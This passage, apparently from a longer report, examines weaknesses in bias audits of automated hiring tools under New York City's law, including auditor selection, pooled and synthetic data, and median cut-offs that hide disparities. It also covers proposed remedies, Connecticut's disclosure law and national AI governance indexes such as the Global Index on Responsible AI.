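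The agency told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to find out why so few people complain, or to set up a way to find violations without relying on complaints, according to Timko and Schmidt. Enforcement may well tighten anyway. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, a new data division and a new commissioner with a reputation for aggressive enforcement. It tells companies to list their automated hiring tools.

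The city also relies on self-reporting for its own software. In August 2026, City & State (2026) reported that a state audit had criticised this. A city spokesperson answered that the latest annual report had documented a record number of tools. That count is a process indicator and does not measure how any of the tools treats people.

### Who pays the auditor

New York's rules disqualify an auditor who helped build or use the tool, or who has a financial interest in the vendor or employer. But the vendor or employer still chooses the auditor and pays the fee. Three firms produced 56% of the 44 audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" its standards even when race or sex was missing for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool on anything.

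A lack of published failures doesn't prove that an auditor is captured by its clients, because a client might repair a failing tool before the audit appears, or stop using it. But a buyer can't tell from the public record which explanation is true. The buyer should ask who paid for the audit, whether an earlier auditor reached a different conclusion, and how often the auditor has failed a client.

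### Averages that pass

An employer in New York may rely on an audit that pools data from other users of the same tool, so the audit it posts can contain little or none of the employer's own data. Gerchick and colleagues found apparently identical results in audits posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington. Auditors may also use test data when real data are scarce. One auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator, so the audit did not test the tool.

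The required comparison at the median score can hide a gap too, because an employer may invite only the top tenth. Suppose two equally large groups have bell curves of scores a quarter of a standard deviation apart:

| Cut-off | Lower-scoring group | Higher-scoring group | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, as in the audit | 45% | 55% | 0.82 |
| Top tenth, as in real use | 7.8% | 12.2% | 0.64 |

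The tool clears the four-fifths rule in the published audit and falls far short of it in use.

Even so, 53% of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8, though none of these ratios was for sex alone. More ratios could be below 0.8, since 83% of the audits lacked data on race or sex for some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues recalculated each group's ratio as if everyone with missing data belonged to that group. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. When they assumed instead that those people were distributed across groups like the people who answered, the figure was 28%. The first assumption can't hold for every group at once, so the lower figure is probably more realistic.

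The researchers cite the term "discrimination-hacking" for choosing data or models because they give flattering figures. Outsiders can rarely show that anyone did so on purpose, but the harm doesn't depend on intent. In the records of pymetrics, pooling positions hid the worst ones. Sarah Bana, who worked on those records, warns in Dunham (2026), *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, that the legal exposure "sits with the hiring firm, not the vendor". *Mobley v. Workday* may extend that exposure to vendors, but an employer still has good reason to demand figures for its own jobs at its own cut-off.

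### Targets that replace the aim

Nearly every audit in the collection reported only the sex and race categories that the law requires. Hardly any measured age, disability or pregnancy, because the law didn't require it, although these were also legal grounds for a discrimination claim. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) built software that runs the required tests automatically. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, they warn other cities and states about the tests' limits, including which groups they cover and how reliable the data are.

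The training service could drift the same way. Staff under pressure over complaints can answer all of them within a day with a standard refusal, and those under pressure over appeals can close the gap in success rates by turning down more appeals from the group that wins more often. It helps to pair each target with a second indicator that gets worse when someone games the target, such as the share of people who complain again about the same thing. Somebody senior should also read 20 random cases a month from start to finish, because a person who gave up in confusion may not show up in any of the ten rows.

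### Remedies and the evidence for them

Gerchick and colleagues make ten recommendations for future laws. Employers would have to register an audit before using a tool, and the agency would keep every audit in one public archive, since the researchers had found employers and auditors replacing last year's audit with a new one at the same web address. Auditors would get more access to the tool. They would have to cover more groups, report gaps across the whole range of scores, show how far missing data could change the result, and follow published rules before announcing that a tool had passed. Employers would have to say who reviews the results and how they act on them, and the agency would have to penalise missing audits. The researchers expect that even all ten would probably not be enough. They say the problems still to solve include licensing auditors and stopping clients from shopping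 around for a favourable opinion.

There is little evidence that such remedies work. The Comptroller found 17 possible problems in the same documents where the agency found one, which suggests that a more thorough check finds much more. The repeat of *Gender Shades* suggests that naming companies in a public test gets them to fix their errors. But researchers would need hiring records from before and after an audit law to learn whether it changes who gets hired, and the published audits don't contain them.

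Connecticut borrowed from New York's law but left out the audit. From October 2027, employers there must tell people that a tool is in use, what it is for and what data it analyses, the Washington Legal Foundation reports. This should make complaints easier, since applicants will know that software assessed them. But they won't learn how their group fares, and legislators removed an earlier requirement to give the main reasons for a refusal.

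### What national indexes measure

Governments and foundations also publish indicators for whole countries. In *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025), the Portulans Institute separates indexes of AI development and adoption from indexes of governance, which mostly assess laws and policies. UNESCO's readiness reports, which are closest to the governance group, describe a country's laws, institutions, skills and infrastructure and recommend next steps for its government.

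The Global Index on Responsible AI is more useful for comparison. For its second edition, released in July 2026, one local expert in each of 135 countries collected evidence from November 2023 to September 2025. The average score was about 35 out of 100, and Norway came top with almost 75. These are some of the results from Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*:

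| Subject | Countries with a law, policy or guideline | Evidence of action |
|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | 55 | 24 of those 55 implement it |
| Cultural and linguistic diversity | 47 | 52 countries have government-led initiatives, some without a policy |
| Disclosure of the government's own algorithms | 18% require it | Weakest of all the indicators |

This edition improves on earlier ones by separating having a policy from carrying it out. But a programme, a budget or an oversight body is still evidence of process rather than outcomes. The Netherlands came fifth, although its welfare, tax and student finance offices produced several of the best-documented failures in this field. Some of its safeguards may exist because of those failures. The score is national, so it does not help a citizen wrongly flagged by one office or reflect the work of a careful service in a low-scoring country.

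Women's share of AI jobs is another popular indicator. The World Economic Forum put it at 22% in 2018, using LinkedIn profiles. In 2023 it put the share at about 30% and said this was roughly 4 points higher than in 2016, which implies about 26% in 2016. Unless the share fell between 2016 and 2018, the two reports count different groups of workers, so the definition of an AI job probably accounts for some of the apparent progress. The indicator also leaves out class and home language, and it doesn't measure what the software does. A more useful indicator for the training service would be the number of native speakers of each language who mark the model's answers, because the error rate for a language can't be measured without them.

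For someone testing a particular service, the most practical figure in the Global Index is the 18%. Most countries do not require public offices to disclose that they use an algorithm, so an outsider may have to confirm that the system exists before asking for its error rates.
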